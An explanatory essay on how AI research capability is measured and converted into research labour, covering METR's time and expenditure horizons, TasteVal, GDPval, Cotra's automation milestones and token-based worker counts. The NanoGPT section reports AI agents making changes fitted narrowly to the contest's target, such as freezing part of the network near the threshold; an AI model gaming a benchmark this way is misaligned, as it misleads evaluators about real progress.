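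METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and some would take people far longer than the old ones, by METR's estimate. Estimates allow longer tasks to be included, but they weaken the link to measured human performance that made the time horizon attractive.

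### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has used working time to define one of its goals, the "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company describes this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal.

A few days of work sounds similar to METR's longest horizons, but "under human direction" makes the goal easier. A system that needs a researcher to put it back on track twice a day could still be a useful intern, but it might fail METR's tests, where it has to finish alone. On the other hand, a skilled researcher at OpenAI probably knows the company's projects well, so what that person does in a few days could take a contractor weeks.

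This may explain part of an apparent contradiction. The writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that its models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with about four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tests. An AI intern could therefore fail often without help and still complete longer tasks with it. The research speedup then depends on how much help the intern needs, which the definition doesn't specify.

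### The budget at which people become the better buy

A longer time horizon could also come from spending more on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if the cost of the best AI agents grew faster than their horizons, the agents would become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthened. So far this doesn't seem to have happened. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen.

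That comparison works for tasks that can be finished. Much AI research instead consists of improving something as far as a budget allows, such as making a training run faster. For such problems, METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on budgets below this horizon and less on budgets above it.

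The measure assumes that agents make quick gains at first but run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR illustrates this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent that can reach only the low branches may fill one basket quickly but can't fill a second from the same tree.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier post, METR (2026) explained that such contests are appealing because they involve real AI research and their history shows roughly how much human effort the progress took.

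To estimate the cost of that effort, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their improvements. These had taken around 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every improvement in the contest. The model's estimates were too low for the six improvements METR could check, so METR raised its estimates. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

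METR then let six AI models work on the problem alone, starting from the record of March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and computing power for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training times, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had the highest figure, $3,300. With that much money, it made training about 1.3% faster, as a person would have (3,300 ÷ 2,500). With $10,000, a person would have made training about 4% faster, but Opus 4.8 finished its run at about 1.5%. METR puts the total human effort in the contest at roughly $250,000, so agents working alone have contributed little by comparison.

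**How far to trust the result.** The price of human work is very uncertain. It leaves out most of the time contestants spent thinking and talking about ideas in the background, as well as the work of outside researchers whose published ideas they used. The horizons are sensitive to it:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
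| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the measure is still useful for comparing models, because changing the human price should leave their order roughly the same. But the order does change at the lowest price, where GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead.

METR also counts the cost of computing power for the agents but not for the contestants. The omission probably matters little. The two contestants interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power in total, or around $300 for each of their 25 records, while the labour for one of the six improvements cost about $3,500.

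The quality of the agents' work is a bigger concern. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some changes, such as freezing part of the network just before training reached the required standard, were too closely fitted to this target. The maintainer liked some others, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

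The choice of starting point can bias the result in either direction. A recent record may already include the improvements that AI finds easily, and AI set at least one of the records before METR's starting point. If the record is old, later solutions may have been in the models' training data. METR found evidence of this when it started some runs from a much earlier record.

One small contest also can't represent AI research in general. A NanoGPT run takes two minutes, but testing an idea for a leading model can require millions of dollars of computing power. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR didn't test the newest models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may do considerably better.

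Most importantly for estimates of speedup, METR measured agents working alone. A person with an AI assistant might outperform either working alone. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI help, not through fully autonomous work. AI could therefore give researchers a large uplift even if its expenditure horizon is $0.

### Sending the people home

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, would say that AI had fully automated AI research and development if firing all of the leading AI company's technical staff slowed the company's technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary".

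She also names three milestones along the way:

- At **adequacy**, AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. Farming hasn't reached this point. Tractors make farmers far more productive, but if all the people stopped working, the tractors would produce nothing.
- At **parity**, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important parts of the work.
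- At **supremacy**, removing the people would speed progress up. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to the best chess programs.

The table gives invented figures for a laboratory whose people and AI together make 100 units of progress a month.

| Stage | Progress without the people | Progress without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 70 |
| Just after adequacy | 2 | 50 |
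| Just after parity | 35 | 30 |
| Full automation under the 25% rule | 80 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100, because people and AI make each other more productive. Just after parity in this example, removing the people would mean losing 65 units, and removing the AI would mean losing 70.

The right-hand column gives the laboratory's progress multiplier. Removing the AI would leave 30 of the 100 units of progress, so AI makes progress 3.3 times as fast (100 ÷ 30). The 25% rule concerns the middle column, so meeting it doesn't imply a large multiplier. Suppose computing power is so scarce that either the staff or the AI could use nearly all of it productively. Firing the staff might then leave 80 units, and removing the AI might leave 85. AI research would be fully automated under the 25% rule, but AI would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast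 (100 ÷ 85).

Cotra presumably expects something different, because she places full automation somewhat beyond parity, which the laboratory in this example hasn't reached. She thinks AI research may reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. Parity would effectively increase the number of researchers from thousands to millions, and she expects this to speed up progress so much that supremacy follows within another year. Whether it does depends on how far extra labour can make up for scarce computing power.

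### What evaluators can observe in advance

Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon as soon as they have access to it, and they have enough past results to extend the trend. Time horizons therefore give forecasters more evidence before a threshold is reached than the other measures here. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a researcher, especially when the tasks used to measure it are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring.

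Unlike a pass rate, the expenditure horizon can show that an apparently capable agent is a poor use of a research budget. Evaluators can measure it on current models if progress on a problem is fairly steady and cheap to score. But if agents are the better buy at every budget, the two curves never cross and there is no horizon to report. METR suggests that if this happened across leading AI research, it would amount to automated research by many definitions, including Cotra's parity. Evaluators could watch for this one problem at a time.

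Cotra's milestones cover parts of research that no test includes, such as noticing that a project is a mistake or persuading colleagues to abandon it. But they are very hard to observe. No company would hand its research to barely adequate AI, and Cotra says she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already passed the milestone of adequacy. To test parity properly, a company would have to remove its people and then, separately, its AI.

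A company could run a smaller experiment by leaving one project to AI for a month, or by observing how much its staff get done when their AI tools are out of service. A short outage would be a poor guide, though, because staff can postpone the work that needs AI until the tools are back.

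## How human performance is measured for the comparison

Time horizons, expenditure horizons and claims that an AI system performs at "expert level" all depend on measurements of human performance, which can differ a lot. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81% and another, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists both as results for "domain experts". A model that scores 75% is therefore above or below expert level depending on which group it is compared with.

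To turn "expert level" into a number, evaluators have to make four choices:

1. whom to recruit, and how many people;
2. how much time, pay and help from tools these people get;
3. how to score their work;
4. which statistic to use as the human baseline, such as the mean, the median or the best attempt.

Pay affects measured human performance because many research tasks can take as much effort as someone is willing to give, and a person paid a flat fee has little reason to keep going.

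### Mean, median or best attempt

Suppose five experts attempt a task and score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200. Their median score is 30 and their mean is 60. An AI system that scores 50 beats four of the five experts and exceeds the median, but it falls below the mean and reaches only a quarter of the best score.

The right statistic for summarizing human performance depends on the question. The median shows how the system compares with a typical expert. The mean is more useful for estimating a whole team's output, if individual results simply add up. The best human attempt is a better guide to whether AI can do something that people can't.

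A best attempt is hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried. If evaluators pick n people at random from a group, the best of them will on average outperform n/(n+1) of the group. This is because if they picked one more person at random, each of the n + 1 people would be equally likely to be the best, so the newcomer would beat the other n with probability 1/(n+1).

The rank of the best of n people varies a lot around its average by chance. The best person falls below quantile x of the group only if all n people do, which happens with probability xⁿ. For example, the best of two people is below the median a quarter of the time.

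| People who attempt the task | Average percentile of the best | Range that contains the best 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 3rd to 98th |
| 2 | 67th | 16th to 99th |
| 3 | 75th | 29th to 99th |
| 9 | 90th | 66th to above the 99th |

The rule assumes that all participants come from one pool. If an evaluator recruits one senior scientist and one student, the scientist will probably do better, but that doesn't put the scientist at the 67th percentile of any actual group. The percentile also refers to the people the evaluator could have recruited, such as researchers who are free for a week of contract work, not the staff of a leading laboratory. And because each person's performance varies from day to day, the best attempt partly reflects luck.

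Burnell and colleagues, who propose reporting percentiles, mention a stricter test in which the system has to match the best person in the sample, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. A maximum also tends to rise with sample size, so paying for nine human attempts instead of two can make AI look worse even though neither the AI nor the people have changed.

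### TasteVal: experts with a fixed amount of computing power

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the best human attempt as its baseline for research taste. The test, published in October, has eight AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. It measures how well someone designs experiments and interprets results, but not how well they choose a problem.

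To separate this from coding skill, the person or model taking the test only describes experiments. The same AI agent then writes and runs the code for every test-taker. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and they were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

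The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much GPU time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the best expert used 40 hours of GPU time to reach their final score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For the published figures on the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units, because a direct comparison with the expert doesn't measure how far a model goes beyond the expert's best score.

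Another, simpler measure is the final score, which is 0 for a deliberately weak solution and 1 for the best expert's solution. It does not depend on how much GPU time the model used.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% confidence interval) | Final score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
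| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

Taken at face value, a multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 needs about 17 GPU hours to match the progress the best expert makes in 40. It is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above 1.

The two measures suggest different rates of progress. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The final score doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The most likely date for a change in its trend was also December 2025, but a change of that size could easily occur by chance (p = 0.12). The data still don't rule out a modest acceleration in final scores.

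Diminishing returns could explain much of the difference. Suppose an expert achieves 90% of their final score in the first 10 hours and the remaining 10% in the next 30. A model that is 11% better throughout would match the expert's final score after 10 hours. Its compute multiplier would be 4, but its final score would be 1.11 times the expert's. A small lead in quality therefore saves a lot of computing power when further improvement is slow. Forecasters can use the compute multiplier directly in models of AI progress, but it would mislead them if returns diminish less sharply in leading laboratories' research.

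Twenty-four experts worked on eight tasks, with an average of three people attempting each task. The human baseline is the best attempt at each task, which should be near the 75th percentile for people like those recruited. Each model's figure is the average of its six attempts at each task. The comparison therefore favours the people, because it sets the best of about three human runs against a typical run of Opus 5.5.

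Using nine experts per task would have set an even higher human standard and lowered the multiplier. The confidence interval doesn't show by how much, because it comes from resampling only the tasks and the models' runs.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automated monitor rejected about 6 of their 49 proposed experiments per run, mostly because the descriptions were too vague. Rejections were 69% less common in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. The rejections probably held the experts back only a little, since rejected proposals used no GPU time.

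A bigger problem is that every task came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had only done the tasks with the scoring method visible, and they might have struggled without it too.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 model solutions. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. With 40 GPU hours, even good researchers mostly combine known methods. If a model beats them on TasteVal, that is good evidence that it is skilled at combining known methods, but weak evidence about whether it would have better new ideas.

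### GDPval: finished work, judged blind

Work in many jobs can't be scored automatically, so evaluators have to ask people which piece of work is better. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues did this for 44 occupations in *GDPval*, using 1,320 tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which introduced the test, gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples.

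The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also needed a record of promotion and management, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a human's work with a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour.

The result is a win rate. If graders were always right and a model always worked at the 60th percentile of these professionals, it would beat a randomly chosen professional 60% of the time. A 60% win rate could also come from a model that always wins on 60% of the tasks and always loses on the rest. That model would be far less useful to an employer who needs every task done.

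In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure includes ties, although TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes it as how often AI did better than an expert. Counting ties can put a model above 50% when it is only level with the professionals. For example, a model that wins 45% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 45% scores 55%.

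Graders also disagree. Two of them gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If there are no ties and graders make mistakes independently, each one picks the better piece of work about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² ≈ 0.71). A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of the comparisons. These errors pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes the gap between people and AI look smaller than it is, whichever is ahead.

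OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but this gain doesn't show how either model compares with professionals. The 47.6% figure is too old to indicate much about current models.

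GDPval has far more tasks than TasteVal, but only 30 per occupation, and five per occupation in the graded set. That is enough for an overall average, but not for a reliable result for a single occupation such as accounting. Because of how they were selected, GDPval's professionals were probably better than most people in their occupations, so a model that matched them half the time would probably be better than the typical worker.

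Every task came with full instructions and all the necessary files. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. When they gave a model less context, it did worse.

A newer test, GDPx from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes AI agents find the context themselves. In one finance assignment, they have to search about 2,000 files on a company takeover, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The best model, Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the tasks. Safety filters caused part of the shortfall, according to Tamindir's Turkish-language report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). GPT-6 Astra would have come first if the three fields where the filters intervened were excluded.

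GDPx's 12% is a pass rate and GDPval's 47.6% is a win rate, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of missing context. The 12% also isn't a comparison with people, which would require professionals to attempt the same tasks within the same eight-hour limit.

### One scale for people and models

Most human baselines cover a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale of AI ability. Its method, which Epoch calls a "Rosetta Stone" for benchmarks, estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A model should do well on benchmarks whose difficulty is below its capability and badly on those above it.

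Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 show which model is better, which helps to show whether test 1 is harder than test 3. With enough overlaps like this, the method can place every model and test on the scale, and so compare even models that have never taken the same test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which is separate from Epoch, extended the method to people by treating groups of them as if they were models. The table shows where each group placed and some of the results that determined its placement.

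| Group | Capability | Some of the test results used |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Online crowd workers: 35% on MMLU, an exam in many subjects |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | People with or pursuing PhDs in other fields: 22% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond; an estimated 90% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams of mathematicians and students: 35% on FrontierMath |
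| Top performers | 4.53 | One winner of three Mathematical Olympiad gold medals: 90% on MATH |

On this scale, GPT-5 scored 2.81, the highest of any model in the data. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab concludes that leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It projects that leading models will pass top performers in October 2027 if the trend continues, with a 95% confidence interval of May 2027 to March 2028. The interval does not include uncertainty about how good top performers are.

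That uncertainty is large, since most groups have only two to four results. The top performers' position depends on one mathematician and one player of a geography game. The mathematician's 90% appears in the data as a score on the hardest level of MATH problems, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's own list of sources suggests it was for problems of all levels.

The committee's position is even less reliable. It depends on two results. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* shows that the first, 79.6% for a finance test, is how often two experts agreed when judging answers, not a score on the questions. The second counts every FrontierMath problem that any of the teams solved, so it is higher than an ordinary team's score.

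The generalists' 22% on GPQA Diamond is also suspicious because it is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Skilled people are unlikely to do worse than chance on a random set of questions, so the set probably favours questions that such people got wrong. That would make generalists look less capable than they are.

The order of the groups also depends on which tests are included. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab removed eight of 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that people find easy and AI used to find hard. With those included, average humans rank above domain experts, because the scale measures difficulty for AI and the common-sense tests have been taken mostly by average people. When the lab filled in some of the missing expert scores by assuming that experts would get full marks on tests average people find easy, most of the expert groups again ranked higher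 than average humans.

A reader of the post objected that AI can't have passed average humans in any ordinary sense, because average humans are still employable. The lab replied that it meant only that leading models answer closed-ended technical questions more accurately than the human groups in the comparison. That is a reasonable reading of the data, though "passed domain experts" implies a much broader claim.

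### Workers who rate AI output

An evaluator can also skip the human attempts and ask workers whether they would accept an AI system's answer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Its first version, from March, drew on more than 17,000 ratings. The July version draws on 60,845, covering 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations.

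GPT-5 wrote short examples of each task, and 41 AI models, including GPT-5 itself, answered them in up to 700 words each. The raters had worked in the occupation and didn't know that the answers came from AI. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it:

- 60% of answers got at least 7, meaning that they were usable without edits.
- 50% got at least 8, meaning that they were at least as good as an average worker's.
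- 27% got a 9, meaning that they were better than an average worker's.

These figures cover models ranging from weak ones of 2023 to the best of mid-2025. For the best models alone, the share of usable answers on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from 60% to over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

The sample is large, but no worker did any of the tasks for comparison. Each rater imagines an "average worker", who may be better or worse than the rater's actual colleagues. The raters also estimate how long each task takes, whereas METR uses timed attempts.

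The recruits are less experienced than GDPval's. They came from Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and needed only six months' experience in the occupation. Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates. Discarding this data makes the remaining ratings more trustworthy, but the amount discarded shows how unreliable cheap recruitment can be.

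Task length had surprisingly little effect on the share of usable answers. Making a task ten times longer lowered that share by only about 7 percentage points from 60%. The drop would be about 26 points with the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's data. They think the most likely reason for the difference is that METR's tasks, mostly in software, are a different kind of work.

Missing context may be another reason. Each task, with all the necessary information, had to fit into about 150 words. If a job takes ten hours and its product is a 700-word answer, much of the time probably goes on gathering facts and talking to people. The AI system gets that information in the prompt, but the rater may still count the time spent collecting it in the ten hours. A long task would then be barely harder for AI than a short one.

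### When people quietly use AI

Undisclosed AI use can distort the results of all these designs. If participants secretly use AI to attempt a task, they probably raise the human baseline, which makes AI look weaker. Using it to judge answers could make AI look stronger, because models often favour their own responses, as Patwardhan and colleagues note.

Both participants and graders have a strong temptation to use AI. The TasteVal experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and any of them could have asked a chatbot what to try next. GDPval's graders could have used one to save most of an hour on every comparison. Older results are safer. For example, the crowd workers who took MMLU did so before ChatGPT existed.

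Using the best attempt as the baseline makes the problem worse. Suppose that one person in five secretly uses AI. The chance that at least one person on a task does so is 36% with two people (1 − 0.8²) and 87% with nine. If AI helps, the best attempt is likely to come from someone who used it, so recruiting more people can make the baseline a worse measure of what people can do without AI. Evaluators could prevent this by watching people work, but supervision raises the cost of each attempt, and most of these samples are already small.

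## Converting a capability level into research labour

Suppose a careful comparison has shown that an AI system codes as well as a laboratory's own engineers. One way to estimate how much research labour it adds is to count how many copies the laboratory could run, which gives a number of workers. Another is to measure how much faster people do certain tasks with its help, then work out how much faster they would do the whole job. A forecaster who confuses the number of workers with the speed-up can be wrong by a large factor.

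### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Researcher uplift expresses AI's help as extra speed, and parallel uplift expresses it as extra researchers. Kwa also calls researcher uplift "serial" uplift.

Greenblatt defines researcher uplift by how much AI helps a company make more powerful AI. He allows the company to spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and gives it a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to adapt to the system. As with TEDAI, the comparison is with people who have only the AI of January 2023. Greenblatt deliberately leaves experimental compute out of the definition, so an uplift of 5 doesn't mean that research goes five times as fast.

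Making researchers ten times as fast increases research output more than having ten times as many of them. Compare 100 researchers who work at ten times normal speed with 1,000 who work at normal speed. The small team can match the large one, because each fast researcher can do ten normal researchers' work in a week, one job after another. It can also do better, because a fast researcher knows how the first job turned out before starting the second and has a tenth as many colleagues to keep informed.

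The large team also risks doing the same work twice. A second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing, whereas doing the same thing twice in a factory doubles the output (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, so doubling research effort less than doubles progress.

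In *AgentRxiv* (2025), for example, one automated laboratory of AI agents wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2% accuracy on its problem. Three such laboratories working at the same time passed intermediate milestones sooner, but they wrote 120 papers in total and reached only 79.8%. Some of the extra work went into similar experiments in different laboratories. Some may reflect how much harder each further improvement was to find, which would have slowed a single fast laboratory too.

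Faster researchers still have to wait a month for an experiment that takes a month to run. Adding people may also bring a wider range of ideas than speeding up the existing researchers would. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. This is a better argument for hiring people than for running more copies of an AI model, because the copies currently share most of their biases.

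### How steep the discount is

Forecasters usually convert a number of workers, N, into an equivalent gain in speed, Y, with the formula Y = N^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might automate AI research, which sets λ to 0.5 for coding labour. Serial uplift (the gain in speed) is therefore the square root of parallel uplift (the gain in numbers), so matching a tenfold gain in speed takes a hundred times as many engineers.

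Other forecasters use different values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the effect of more researchers on technological progress. Greenblatt and Lifland assume about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 employees, but 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000.

| λ | Speed equivalent of 10 times as many researchers | Speed equivalent of 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 |
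| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

The highest value in the table is less than three times the lowest for a tenfold increase, but more than twenty times the lowest for a thousandfold increase. The choice of exponent therefore matters most for the huge workforces that AI might make possible.

There is little evidence to settle the choice. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Historical data don't help much either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates for three areas of AI research and gets an exponent of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The paper warns that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains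 attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

The exponent may also change as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing workforce would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide, which would make each further addition less useful. Trammell argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at any given time. For example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

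These conversions make it important to say whether an uplift figure is a speedup or a multiple of the number of engineers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the model, estimated that coding uplift will be about 20 when AI can replace a company's programmers. The group describes coding uplift as a speedup. Under its square-root rule, working 20 times as fast is equivalent to having 400 times as many engineers. A reader who thought the 20 was a multiple of the number of engineers would convert it to a speedup of only about 4.5.

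### Counting artificial researchers

The best-known way to count AI workers is to divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to a day of one researcher's work. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. The workforce is therefore

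10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow the tokens per researcher-day to be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run 7 million "digital workers". The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million, largely because it is unclear how many tokens a person's working day is worth. Epoch AI tried two approaches, starting from 19 trillion tokens a day:

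- People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. That gives 80 million workers.
- GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a METR task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Basing the estimate on METR's tasks seems better, because a token of human thought may achieve more or less than a token from GPT-5. An older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, and gives an estimate of only about 100,000 workers.

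A token count measures how much a model writes, not how good the work is. Epoch AI's figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Chan and colleagues instead imagine future systems with expert-level skill, and assume these cost about as much to run as today's. They might cost far more. If an expert-level system had to generate a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, the figure of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000.

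Even a correct count of artificial researchers is a poor guide to whether they could do the best research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an enormous number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. The calculation also includes all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though much of it serves paying customers. Using a fifth of this capacity for research would provide 4 million artificial researchers rather than 20 million.

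**Coordination.** The result is a number of workers, which still has to be converted into a speedup. If a company with 2,000 human researchers (an invented number) added 20 million artificial ones of the same skill, it would have about 10,000 times as many researchers. With an exponent of 0.5, this is equivalent to making the original staff 100 times as fast. With 0.75 the factor is 1,000, and with 0.3 it is 16. By comparison, a tenfold error in the tokens per researcher-day changes the answer for an exponent of 0.5 by only a factor of 3.2.

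Artificial researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that, without years of training, new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and experiment logs. He expects this to raise the number of researchers a field can use, perhaps by a lot, but not without limit. To find the limit, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

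A company can also run fewer copies of an AI at a higher speed. Greenblatt and Lifland describe a future company with enough computing power for 10 million AI researchers at human speed, or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. The total amount of work is the same. But under the square-root rule, the 10 million are worth one researcher working about 3,200 times as fast (√10,000,000), while the 200,000 are worth one working about 22,000 times as fast (50 × √200,000). The faster workforce is therefore about seven times as valuable. In practice the gap would be smaller, because AI models run more efficiently at lower speeds, but a company would still have a strong reason to run its AI researchers fast.

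### What faster coding is worth

Counting workers makes most sense for a system that can do the whole job. Today's systems speed up some parts of the job much more than others. In the hypothetical laboratory, 100 researchers used to spend half their time on code and now write it eight times as fast. What is their researcher uplift?

If every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, a project that used to take 8 hours of each now takes 1 hour of coding and 8 hours of other work. The researchers finish it in 9 hours instead of 16, which is 1.78 times as fast.

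This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies to science. If AI makes a share b of the work g times as fast, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − b + b/g) times as fast. However large g is, the speedup cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − b), which is 2 in this laboratory.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the law to estimate the most that AI could speed up science as a whole. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% consists of new insights, each of which depends on the one before, then AI that instantly does the routine work would make science ten times as fast. The essay argues that more AI agents cannot shorten this chain of insights. That is plausible, but faster agents could, so the limit of ten holds only while the insights keep arriving at human speed.

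Amdahl's law also assumes that faster coding doesn't change how people do research, but it probably does. A researcher who is unsure which of five analyses is right might once have spent an afternoon thinking about it. With AI, they can code all five and compare the results, using extra code in place of some of the thinking.

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily this happens. At s = 0, extra code can't replace any other work. The higher s is, the more easily it can. Economists often model this with a formula in which a researcher's output depends on the amount of code, c, and the amount of other work, o:

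output = [b·c^r + (1 − b)·o^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

If researchers divide their time so as to produce as much as possible, their uplift is

U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1)).

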